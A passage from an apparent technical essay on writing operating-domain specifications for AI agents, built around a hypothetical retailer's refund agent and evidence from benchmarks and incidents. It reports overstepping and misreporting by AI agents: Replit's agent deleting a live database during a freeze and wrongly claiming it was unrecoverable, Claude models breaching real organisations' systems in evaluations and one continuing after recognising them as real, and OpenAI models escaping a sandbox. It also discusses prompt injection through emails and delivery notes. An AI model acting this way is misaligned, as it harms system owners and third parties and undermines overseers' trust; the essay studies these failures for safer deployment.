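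Blocking an agent from a target system may also leave an indirect route to it. Replit's agent can now read the live database through a copy but can't change it. The agent can add and delete columns in the development database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has no permission to alter the live database but has some authority to do so. How much authority it has depends on how carefully the user reads the warnings.

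### Undoing a change

After the deletion, the agent told SaaStr that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr recovered it. According to The Stack, Masad had posted that Replit had backups and that restoring a whole project took one click. An agent's own statement is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can undo its actions. Relatedly, Cuneo and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's account of an action separate from the authoritative record of what was executed.

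Reversing an agent's action usually has a deadline and depends on somebody other than the agent. A Replit customer who deletes a live database by mistake has seven days to ask Replit's support staff to restore it before the deletion becomes permanent. Restoring a backup also loses any changes made since it was created. If a retailer takes 40 orders an hour and its last backup is six hours old, it would lose 240 orders.

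Some of an agent's actions have effects outside the target system. If the agent pays a bad claim, the retailer can restore its order database to yesterday's state, but the money will still be in the customer's account. An entry such as "reversible: yes" is therefore not detailed enough. The retailer could instead write that staff can restore the order database to any hour of the past week but can recover a refund only by asking the customer.

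### A simulation with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a larger gap between the environment its testers assumed and the one its models were in. Anthropic tests its Claude models on exercises in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden text. In three of these exercises, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

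The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran these exercises for it, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. In one exercise, the fictional organisation had the same name as a real website, and because the machines were online, the name led to a real business.

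The models had limited means of noticing that their targets were real. Builders of such exercises deliberately include realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in four runs that the systems were real, and it carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model instead stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

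The breaches occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. We can't infer from this how often a model would attack a real organisation if it had an open connection and a prompt saying it had none, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had both.

Park takes the term "dependability exposure" from Michael Jackson, who used it for a machine that operates on false assumptions about the world without checking them. The term fits both companies' accidents, although people made the assumption first and the agent inherited it. Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the exercises began would have helped. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. The retailer would be wise both to test the environment by checking the connection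 and to change the configuration by rewriting the prompt.

### Whether a sandbox is a setting

Engineers use "sandbox" for a boundary and also for what is inside it, which makes it the hardest case among target systems. Anthropic's exercises contained at least four things that somebody might mean by the word:

- the sentence in the prompt denying internet access
- the network setting that should have closed the connection
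- the state of the connection during the run
- the fictional organisation's computers

The prompt is configuration, and so is the network setting when the deployer controls it. Here, however, Irregular ran the machines, so the setting was much like the code of a tool on another company's server. The state of the connection is an environment attribute, and the fictional computers are target systems.

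Suppose the retailer runs the refund agent in a sandbox that should let it contact only the order database, the email server and the payments provider. The configuration correctly lists "Outside connections: blocked", but the block might not work. To test it before each day's work, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach another address that the retailer owns, and the harness could refuse to start the agent if the attempt succeeded. A successful attempt would show that the agent was outside its operating domain even though its settings had not changed since the day before. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the block works, since some other address might still be open.

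A sandbox can also fail because the agent breaks it. In an incident OpenAI disclosed earlier that month, its models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which Claude models used a connection that was already open. Because OpenAI's agent changed its own environment, a check before the run might have found nothing wrong, and the retailer would need to keep checking while the agent works.

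### The same mistake on a test copy

Neither company ran an experiment with the same agent doing the same tasks on a test system and a live one. Such an experiment might not show much, because the agent could behave identically on both.

Suppose the retailer gave the agent a tool for correcting order records, and the agent damaged a record in one task out of 1,000. Over 500 tasks, the expected number of damaged records would be 0.5, whichever database the agent was using. An engineer would reload the test copy in ten minutes, but an error in the live database might mean that a customer received the wrong fridge. A change of target system can therefore change the consequences of each failure without changing the agent's success rate.

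The retailer needs more testing where a failure would do more damage. If an agent has no failures in n independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. A retailer that tolerates one failure in 1,000 on the test copy therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. If it tolerates only one in 100,000 on the live database, it needs about 300,000, even if the live orders are no harder to process. Few retailers would run that many tests, so making failures less damaging would be more practical, for instance by delaying each correction for an hour so that staff can cancel it.

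### Counterparties and the tau-bench experiments

A counterparty can respond to the agent and has aims that the agent's developer doesn't set. The retailer can check whether a sender has logged in, how many claims the account has made this year, and sometimes whether the sender is a person or a program. It can't check what the sender wants, although a third claim for the same kettle gives some indication.

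The configuration can list permitted senders, for example so that the agent accepts claims only from customers' accounts. The list doesn't control who uses those accounts, and a customer may give his password to his son or to the consumer app that started filing claims in March.

Researchers have varied this dimension while holding the agent fixed, mostly with a benchmark called τ-bench. In each task, an agent with tools, a database and a company policy serves an airline or retail customer who wants something, such as a return. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. A retail task succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

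Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 human participants and kept the same GPT-5.2 agent and all 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. At those rates, a test with the most favourable simulators would miss 142 failures per 1,000 conversations.

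The simulated customers seem to have been easier to serve than real ones. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while a person might ask for help with a return without saying which one. Real customers also complained more when things went wrong.

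Lower agent success doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four of the 31 simulators were models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models having trouble following the instructions for their roles. One sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. When the researchers told another model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a set of 50 tasks.

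The agent's success rate also depends on who judges it. Human participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and rated 33% of its successes as failures or only partial successes. They presumably disagreed with the benchmark partly because a customer may be satisfied with a polite, correct refusal, and partly because customers can't see the database. The 63.6% and 77.8% figures are still comparable if the benchmark scored both in the same way, but neither measures how many of the retailer's customers would be happy.

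### Different customers, same agent

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail half of τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap wide enough to reverse a comparison between two similar agents. Seshadri and colleagues caution that newer models may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, so some of the increase may not come from playing the customer better.

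The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States and 67.8% of the time when GPT-4o played the customer, but these rates come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable. The people worked on 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. Seshadri and colleagues defined the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). The average simulated rate on the 18 tasks is therefore 50%, which is 4.8 percentage points above the rate with people.

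The small average gap hides larger ones. Seshadri and colleagues measure miscalibration as

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. This came to 15.1 percentage points for the US participants. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with a simulated rate of 60% it managed only 39.0%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but not in this sum.

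Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Some tasks in the 0% group were probably like this, and the agent would have done better on them in another round with simulated customers too. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the gap at 60%.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of conversations) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second,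 so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria and those in the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

This finding is awkward for an operating domain because the agent works less well for some customers, and D(c), the set of situations that somebody has shown the agent handles, might exclude them. A shop can't decently list "customers who speak Standard American English" as an operating condition and do nothing more. It has to improve the agent or make sure that a person can take over any conversation that is going badly. Recording the gap is still worthwhile, since a single average would have hidden it.

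### Impatient customers and customers that are agents

Researchers can also change a simulated customer's manner without changing what the customer wants. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four kinds of uncooperative behaviour and adds them to simulated customers in τ-bench and in tasks based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel and bookings. Strong agents did significantly worse with these customers. The retailer could test its own agent this way before a busy season, when customers are likely to be less patient.

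In all such tests, a conversation can fail because the simulated customer made a mistake. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore scores the simulator separately from the agent, on how well it keeps to its assigned role rather than how closely it resembles a person. The customer controls when the agent receives information, and in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, can also act on the shared environment. In the refund example, a customer might cancel a return on the shop's website while the agent is still processing it. The customer is then a counterparty who is also changing one of the agent's target systems.

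The 77.8% is not a reliable estimate of the refund agent's success rate with other companies' agents, even though the simulated customers are also AI agents. The simulators were playing people who wanted the task done and mostly cooperated. The consumer app is meant to get refunds for its members, and its developers may have built it to keep arguing. The refund agent could do better or worse with it than with people, and the only way to find out is to test it on claims from such apps.

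An agent that another agent calls as a tool is the hardest case to classify. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* allows an agent's tools to include other agents. Suppose the courier offers an agent that reports on lost parcels, and the retailer adds it to the refund agent's tool list. The courier's agent should count as a counterparty, even though it looks like a tool and the right to call it is a setting. It can ask questions, refuse, and give a different answer tomorrow, and the courier may prefer an answer that doesn't make it liable for the kettle. If the retailer had written the second agent and controlled its instructions, it would be more natural to treat both as one configured system and test them together.

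Replacing every simulated customer with a person would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues propose using simulators to compare agents widely, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and both easy and hard cases. Their study has limits that matter for the retailer. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans acting out a script, and there were three conversations per task. Real customers with a broken fridge may be less patient than paid participants.

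### Content sources and who could have changed them

The most useful facts about a content source are who wrote the text and who could have altered it before the agent read it. These may be different people. For example, a courier may write a damage report and send it to a customer, who forwards it to the retailer. The customer could have edited the report before forwarding it.

For a piece of text t, let W(t) be the set of parties who could have affected its contents by the time the agent reads it. For a forwarded report, W(t) contains the courier and the customer. If the harness instead downloads the report from the courier's website, W(t) contains only the courier, assuming nobody has broken into the site. The words may be identical in both cases. If the agent writes a summary s of several texts, then

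W(s) = W(t₁) ∪ W(t₂) ∪ … ∪ W(tₙ),

so a summary of ten reliable documents and one stranger's email is partly the stranger's work.

The allowed sites and file types are configuration, but their contents are part of the environment. As with Replit's databases, what is at an address can change while the address stays the same. The page that the retailer's engineers read in June may be quite different by December. A list that allows a kettle manufacturer's website also allows its customer reviews, which anybody can write.

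An order database is the hard case because it seems like the retailer's most trustworthy source. Staff enter the prices, but customers type the delivery notes. Even if the agent reads only the retailer's own records, W(t) for a delivery note includes every customer. The retailer therefore has to assign authors field by field, which is tedious but not difficult.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* lists several systems that keep track of such things automatically. FIDES uses information-flow control, a computer security method, to track the confidentiality and integrity of the data an agent handles. CaMeL separates control flow from data flow, which roughly means that text from outsiders can supply values but can't choose what the agent does next. For the refund agent, the retailer's instructions would fix the steps: find the order, check the policy and pay the recorded price. The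 email would supply only an order number, so a hidden instruction to pay the full amount at once could not change those steps. A dishonest customer could still supply his neighbour's order number.

This approach makes the refund agent less flexible. Nearly everything it does starts from an email, so a strict rule that no payment may depend on a customer's words would stop it from working. A looser rule might allow the customer's words to determine which policy applies, but never the amount or destination of the money. Some honest claims, such as one for the missing half of a set of chairs, won't fit this rule and will have to go to the clerk.

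### Measuring planted instructions by source

To show that a source is inside the domain, the retailer has to test the same agent on text from different sources. It could plant the same harmless instruction, such as a request to end the reply with a particular word, in the body of an email, in an attachment, in a delivery note and on the courier's tracking page. It would then run the agent 500 times on each and count how often the agent follows the instruction. An average over all four could hide differences between them, since the agent might ignore such requests in emails but follow them in delivery notes, which are less suspicious.

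A perfect score would be less comforting than it looks. With no failures in 500 runs, the 3/n rule allows a true rate of up to 0.6%. If somebody sends 200 hostile emails and each succeeds independently with that probability, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

A 0.6% rate would be tolerable for an ordinary error, but a hostile sender needs only one success and can keep trying with different wording. Assuming a fixed rate therefore understates the retailer's risk. The number of attempts a source permits is also worth recording, alongside who writes its content. Anybody can send 200 emails in an afternoon, but a customer has to place an order to submit each delivery note.

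### What can answer back

A customer who emails the retailer is both a counterparty and a content source, and the two roles need different tests. The retailer can test how the agent handles texts by reusing saved ones, because their content doesn't depend on what the agent does. Testing how the agent handles a counterparty requires a person or program that reacts to its replies. If the retailer runs 1,000 old emails through the agent, it learns how the agent reads claims but very little about how the agent behaves when a customer argues with its third refusal.

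The table gives the roles of several things around the refund agent.

| Item | Target system | Counterparty | Content source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Yes | No | Yes, including customers' delivery notes |
| Payments account | Yes | No | Only its confirmations and errors |
| Customer | No | Yes | Yes, through emails and attachments |
| Courier's tracking page | No | No | Yes |
| Consumer app | No | Yes | Yes, through the claims it files |
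| Clerk | No | Yes | Yes, through replies to the agent |

A website's owner can make a normally static page respond to its visitors. The site might recognise an automated visitor and show it different text from what a person would see, or change its wording after watching what earlier visitors did. The page is then closer to a counterparty's side of a slow conversation, and a copy saved last month is no longer a fair test. The retailer can get some warning by fetching the same page both as the agent does and through an ordinary browser, then comparing the two versions.

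### Time, connection and jurisdiction

The time of day and the date also pass the four tests for belonging to the environment. The agent can't set the time, a copy of the agent in Australia would work at different hours, the project didn't build the calendar, and the retailer can only make assumptions about what happens on a given date. A schedule that switches the agent off at six, however, is a setting. Six o'clock usually matters because of something else, such as the reviewer going home.

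SaaStr announced a freeze during which nobody was supposed to change anything, but nothing enforced it, and the agent kept the same access to the same database. SaaStr concluded that nobody could truly enforce a freeze on Replit as it then worked. Masad promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, which would let a customer start a freeze by changing the agent's settings.

A model can also be wrong about the date. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model noticed that the year on its computers was 2026 and took this as evidence that the environment was staged. Anthropic doesn't explain the inference, but a model's training data ends before the model is put to use, so a correct date can look fictional to it. The refund agent has to work out whether an order is within the payments provider's 180-day limit, so the harness should give it the date and testers should check that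 the agent uses that date.

For a vehicle, connectivity usually matters because a connection might be missing. An agent can also leave its domain because of a connection that nobody expected, as Anthropic's models did, and a working connection can deliver old information. Replit's agent, for example, reads live data from a copy, where very recent changes can take a moment to appear. If the refund agent's lookup tool worked like that, a customer who cancelled an order and emailed a minute later might receive an answer that treated the order as active. The retailer can measure the delay, and an operating condition could limit it to, say, 30 seconds.

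Jurisdiction means which authorities' rules apply to a given case. In Cuneo and colleagues' approach, an organisation identifies the jurisdictions for each use of an agent, then keeps a record of its obligations. The record separates laws from contracts, professional duties and the organisation's own policies, and gives each obligation a source and an owner. Obligations can depend on more than location. They mention the EU's AI Act, under which an organisation also has to consider a system's intended purpose and its own role, for example whether it built the system or only uses it.

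The retailer chooses which countries it delivers to, but legislators decide what customers there are owed. If a parliament extended the period for returning goods, the agent would start refusing claims it should pay, even though its instructions, customers and order records hadn't changed. A slow database or an impatient customer can make the agent worse at following the returns policy, whereas the new law would change which decisions are correct. The retailer's old test results would then be marked against out-of-date answers.

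An order's delivery address doesn't always settle which country's rules apply. A customer might live in one country, have a fridge delivered to her mother in another, and ask for a refund while on holiday in a third. The retailer could leave such orders outside the agent's operating domain and send them to the clerk, who may have to ask a lawyer.

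## Writing a specification that keeps the two apart

The retailer could now list its agent's settings separately from the conditions around it. But the conditions may not stay valid when the settings change, because the evidence for each one comes from tests of a single configuration, and changing the harness alone can make a large difference to the results. The retailer therefore can't install a new model every spring and assume that the rest of the document still holds.

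### One benchmark under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. Scores depend on how efficiently the player uses its actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games under two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

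Those two scores used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Comparing along the rows is fairer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

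Switching harnesses changed Astra's score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45.2 points with the Standard harness, but by only 3.2 with the Provider Adapter. A rule such as "keep reasoning effort high" would therefore be essential with the Standard harness but make little difference with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already offered an explanation for gaps like this for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3%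 to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also support this explanation.

The refund agent could have a similar problem. If its harness drops the oldest messages, the agent may handle short claims well but forget, by a customer's fortieth email, that she has already accepted a replacement kettle. The longest conversation inside its operating domain would then depend on a harness setting.

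### How much a new harness usually matters

The ARC result is an extreme case. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and then reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when the harness was swapped, and the same share changed when the same harness was run again. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model.

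Other coding results are similar. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers three models and three harnesses, the choice of task explains 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

Outside coding the evidence is more mixed. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst of five harnesses for the same model. Part of that gap may be chance, since the best of five scores beats the worst even when the harnesses are equally good. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that switching between τ-bench's four built-in harnesses shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 15, each attempted once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that agreement between model rankings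 under different harnesses ranges from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

The retailer therefore can't know in advance whether a new harness will matter. It can find out by running its old claims twice with the old harness and once with the new one, then checking whether the new results differ from the old ones by more than the two old runs differ from each other.

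Researchers have also kept the harness fixed and changed the conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general-assistant tasks and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded each request five ways, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and altered names and formats in the tools' interfaces. To score robustness they used

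R = min(A′/A, 1),

where A is the success rate under normal conditions and A′ the rate under changed ones. If the refund agent settled 90% of claims correctly in their original wording and 81% after rewording, R would be 0.9.

Most of the models coped well with tool failures and altered formats, but some handled rewording much better than others. For the retailer, this suggests testing several phrasings of the same refund request. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results, so even these findings about conditions are specific to the configurations tested.

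### Aircraft with a part out of order

Aviation has an established way of stating which conditions go with which configuration. With some exceptions, US rules forbid an aircraft to take off with broken instruments or equipment unless it has an approved minimum equipment list, according to eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*. The aircraft's designer writes a master list for each type of aircraft, and the airline writes its own, which matches the master list or is stricter, according to SKYbrary's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)*.

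The US Federal Aviation Administration gives two examples in *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). A flight that stays out of icing conditions doesn't need working de-icing equipment, and an aircraft that won't fly at night may not need a working landing light. In both cases the airline makes up for a worse configuration by accepting narrower conditions. Permission to fly with the broken part is temporary, so the airline has to repair it. Any airworthiness item that isn't on the minimum equipment list must work.

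Actual entries are more complicated. One entry in the Boeing 737 master list allows an item to be inoperative in the closed position, provided that both air-conditioning packs and any recirculation fans run while the aircraft taxis. FAA's *Final Comment Log* (2022) shows that the agency supplied text missing from this condition after a reviewer noticed the omission. The condition concerns other equipment and a phase of operation, not the weather, so a useful entry may have to tie one setting to another as well as to the outside world.

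A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) connects equipment with weather more directly. If an airline can reasonably expect thunderstorms that weather radar could detect, it may not dispatch a plane at night or under instrument flight rules unless the plane's radar works. An equipment list can't override such rules.

Under the guidance in EASA's *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014), manufacturers assessing a missing item consider the next external event that the item was there to protect against. The retailer could do the same before it switches off a filter that screens attachments. The agent might work perfectly at first, but the retailer needs to know what will happen when the next hostile attachment arrives.

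### Certificates with assumptions

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, treat configuration and environment separately. A certificate covers a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, and the accompanying documents list assumptions about the environment in which customers will use it.

Windows 2000, for example, earned a certificate in 2002 for meeting a set of requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The certificate covered specific editions with Service Pack 3 and one named fix. One of that profile's assumptions is that any other systems the product communicates with are under the same management and follow the same security policy.

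A company could therefore copy every evaluated setting but break the assumption by connecting the computer to the open internet. Or it could keep the computer on a well-run office network but install a different service pack, which would take it out of the evaluated configuration. The certificate wouldn't cover either computer. The evidence for the refund agent can stop applying in the same two ways, and the arrival of other companies' agents closely resembles a breach of the Windows assumption.

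As with an automated vehicle, something has to detect when the refund agent leaves its domain, so the specification should include a way to observe each condition.

### The refund agent's specification

The retailer starts with the configuration. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that anyone submitting a result state the model, harness version, dataset version and a hash of the environment. A hash is a short code calculated from files, and it changes if anyone edits them. The retailer can store hashes of its instructions, tool descriptions and test claims, and have the harness check them against the current files each morning.

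**Configuration record 14, adopted on 1 June**

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact release, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Release 3.2; keeps reasoning between steps; summarises long conversations; supplies today's date |
| Instructions | Version 9, based on the returns policy of 1 May |
| Order lookup | Read only; own credential; address of the live database |
| Refund tool | Retailer's own code, version 6; one payment per order; $200 at most |
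| Email tool | Read and reply, support inbox only |
| Tool descriptions | Saved copies; the harness refuses any other text |
| Outside connections | Order database, email server and payments provider only |
| Memory | No notes between conversations |

The next table leaves out the settings the retailer chooses for the agent. Its ranges come from the retailer's tests, so it also leaves out gift-card orders, which the agent handled badly.

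**Conditions for record 14**

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the retailer observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Order records | Live, at most 30 seconds old | Staff place a real order each morning, and the harness looks it up and times the delay |
| Database layout | Names, units and date format of 1 June | The harness looks up ten known orders and compares every field |
| Payment service | Pays once per order | The harness sends the same small refund twice on a test account |
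| Payment method | One bank card | Field in the order record |
| Sender | Customer logged in, asking about their own order | Login and order record |
| Author of the messages | A person | No direct check; claims per account each week, and a sample that the clerk reads |
| Attachment | None, or the customer's own | The harness can see that there is one, but not who wrote it |
| Clerk | Answers within one working day | Age of the oldest request in the queue |
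| Return law | One country, rules of 1 June | Delivery address; a lawyer checks every three months |

Neither table can express a rule that depends on both a setting and a condition. Christensen and colleagues describe a similar division within an ODD. Its taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, and its ontology covers how the parameters affect one another, as when an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. The retailer's third table serves the same purpose as the ontology, but it relates the agent's settings to conditions in its environment.

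**Links for record 14**

| What the agent may do | When | Otherwise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The database layout matches | Acknowledge the email and pass it to the clerk | Ten known orders, daily |
| Pay up to $200 | Every condition above is met | Look up the order and leave payment to the clerk | 396 of 400 claims correct |
| Read an attachment | The sender is a verified customer | The harness withholds it | Tests with customers' own text |
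| Pay after reading an attachment | The clerk approves | No payment | None yet for other people's text |
| Promise an answer from the clerk | The clerk is answering within a day | Give no date | Queue records |

Letting the agent read attachments only from verified customers does not ensure that those customers wrote them, since a verified customer may forward a courier's report. The fourth row covers this gap, but the clerk now has to approve the claim of everyone who sends a photograph of a broken kettle. The retailer could remove that row after testing the agent on attachments that someone other than the customer wrote.

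Keeping the three tables separate makes it easy for a retailer to tell whether the agent or its surroundings have changed. It also lets the retailer and its garden-furniture company use the same configuration record, each with its own conditions and evidence. A retailer might still prefer to merge the tables, since the links mention both settings and conditions.

### A tool is added

In September the retailer adds a tool that books a courier to collect a returned item. This creates configuration record 15, with the tool, its description and a credential for the courier's booking service. The conditions table needs a row for that service, including whether the courier serves the customer's address. The links table needs a row that allows a booking only after the agent has found a valid claim.

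The obvious claims to test are those that need a collection, but the retailer also has to rerun those that don't, because the agent will see the new tool's description in every conversation. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), an unnecessary tool could make a model fail a question it had answered correctly without the tool. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that several models succeeded less often as the researchers added irrelevant tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), where tools changed over time, adding tools was among the changes that substantially lowered agents' scores.

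To compare the records, the retailer can run the same 400 single-card claims through both and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose record 15 gets 10 claims wrong that record 14 got right, and record 14 gets 2 wrong that record 15 got right. If the two were equally good, each of these 12 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

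2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² ≈ 0.039,

so the new tool has probably made the agent worse. This is McNemar's exact test, which Liu and Han also use. The retailer's 50 gift-card claims would reveal much less. In Liu and Han's coding experiments, a set of 45 tasks was enough to detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

The retailer should also reread its old conditions with the new permission in mind, as Hardy's story of the compiler suggests. Customers type their own delivery notes, which were fairly harmless while the agent could only look up orders and pay refunds. With the new tool, a note like "collect from number 14" could send a courier to a neighbour's house.

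The retailer does not have to hurry. Record 14 can keep handling claims while record 15 receives copies of them, with record 15's refunds and bookings logged but not sent.

### The order database is migrated

Suppose the engineers then move the orders to a new database at the same address. The configuration record stays the same because the agent's settings haven't changed, but the row for the database's layout in the conditions table changes. The evidence for every link that relies on an order record is now out of date.

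*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) includes a similar task, in which an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format. An agent that has learned the old layout has to notice the change and discard what it learned. The refund agent has an advantage because it keeps no notes, although its instructions may still mention an old column name.

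Renamed columns may be easier to handle, since most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped with altered names and formats. Wrong but plausible values are harder to catch. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged such values far less often than explicit errors. Suppose the old database stored dates month first and the new one stores them day first. A customer who bought a kettle on 5 March asks on 20 May to return it because she doesn't like the colour, and the retailer allows 30 days for such returns. The agent reads "05/03" as 3 May, concludes that the order is 17 days old instead of 76, and issues the refund. The price is correct and the payments provider accepts refunds for 180 days, so no tool reports an error.

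The harness's daily check would catch this change if one of the ten known orders had a date such as 5 March, but not if they all had dates such as 4 April, which looks the same in both formats. The retailer should therefore choose orders whose fields would show a change.

Before the agent resumes, a script can compare a few thousand orders in the old and new databases, field by field, without using the model. The retailer should then rerun all its test claims, since every claim begins with a lookup. It doesn't need to repeat its tests of the payment service, which hasn't changed.

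Meanwhile the agent should acknowledge each email and pass it to the clerk. Letting it look up orders and only suggest refunds would be risky, because the clerk might trust a date the agent had misread. Reading from the old database would give correct dates but miss any order cancelled after the move.

### Another company's agent writes in

When a consumer app starts filing claims, the retailer doesn't have to edit any of the three tables. The conditions already require a person to write the messages, so these claims are outside the domain. Under the link for payments, the agent may look up the order, but the clerk makes the payment.

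The app is hard to notice because it may log in with the customer's password and so pass the sender check. A rise in claims per account or the clerk's weekly sample would eventually reveal it, but some claims would get through first.

Leaving everything to the clerk may not work for long. If 40 of the retailer's 100 daily claims come from the app and each takes six minutes, the clerk spends four hours a day on them. The retailer could limit this arrangement to two weeks, using a time limit like those in minimum equipment lists. By then it would have to extend the domain, hire help or stop accepting claims from the app.

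To extend the domain, the retailer would have to test record 14 in live conversations with agents that argue, instead of on saved emails. It could run 300 conversations with agents instructed to win refunds they aren't owed. If none succeeded, it could be about 95% confident that the rate of wrongful payments to agents of that kind was below 1%. It would then change the row on authors and record the new evidence in the links table, but the configuration record would still be number 14.

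If several of those agents won refunds, the retailer might add a setting that sends a claim to the clerk after the third refusal. The change would create a new configuration record, and the retailer would have to check that the setting hadn't made its own agent worse with ordinary customers, some of whom also need to explain themselves four times.

### Conditions nobody can check

Nobody can directly check two of the conditions in the table, the author of the messages and the author of an attachment. The "how observed" column stops the retailer from presenting an assumption as a check, but the retailer still has to test the agent more widely or restrict it, as with any condition that is hard to observe.

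Relying on the agent to notice is a weak alternative. In one of ComplexMCP's shopping tasks, an agent added items to a basket that already contained a banana and checked out without looking at the basket. The harness should run the checks it can, such as comparing the known orders, instead of leaving them to the model.

Open-ended tools cause a different problem. If the refund agent had a web browser, the retailer could list the five sites where it had tested the agent and send everything else to the clerk. But a site can redesign its checkout overnight, and the conditions table would need a row for each kind of page and pop-up. The retailer would probably do better to replace the browser with narrower tools. A company that sells a general browsing agent can't do that, so it would have to name a few tested uses in its specification and state that it has little evidence for the rest.

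### Upkeep

Upkeep also costs money. Liu and Han cite a study which found that popular coding harnesses have more than two releases a day. If the retailer installed every release and reran 450 claims each time, it would run at least 27,000 test claims a month. Updating once a month would reduce this to 450. The same study found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain in score and nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed, so the retailer might not lose much by waiting. However, it should install security fixes sooner.

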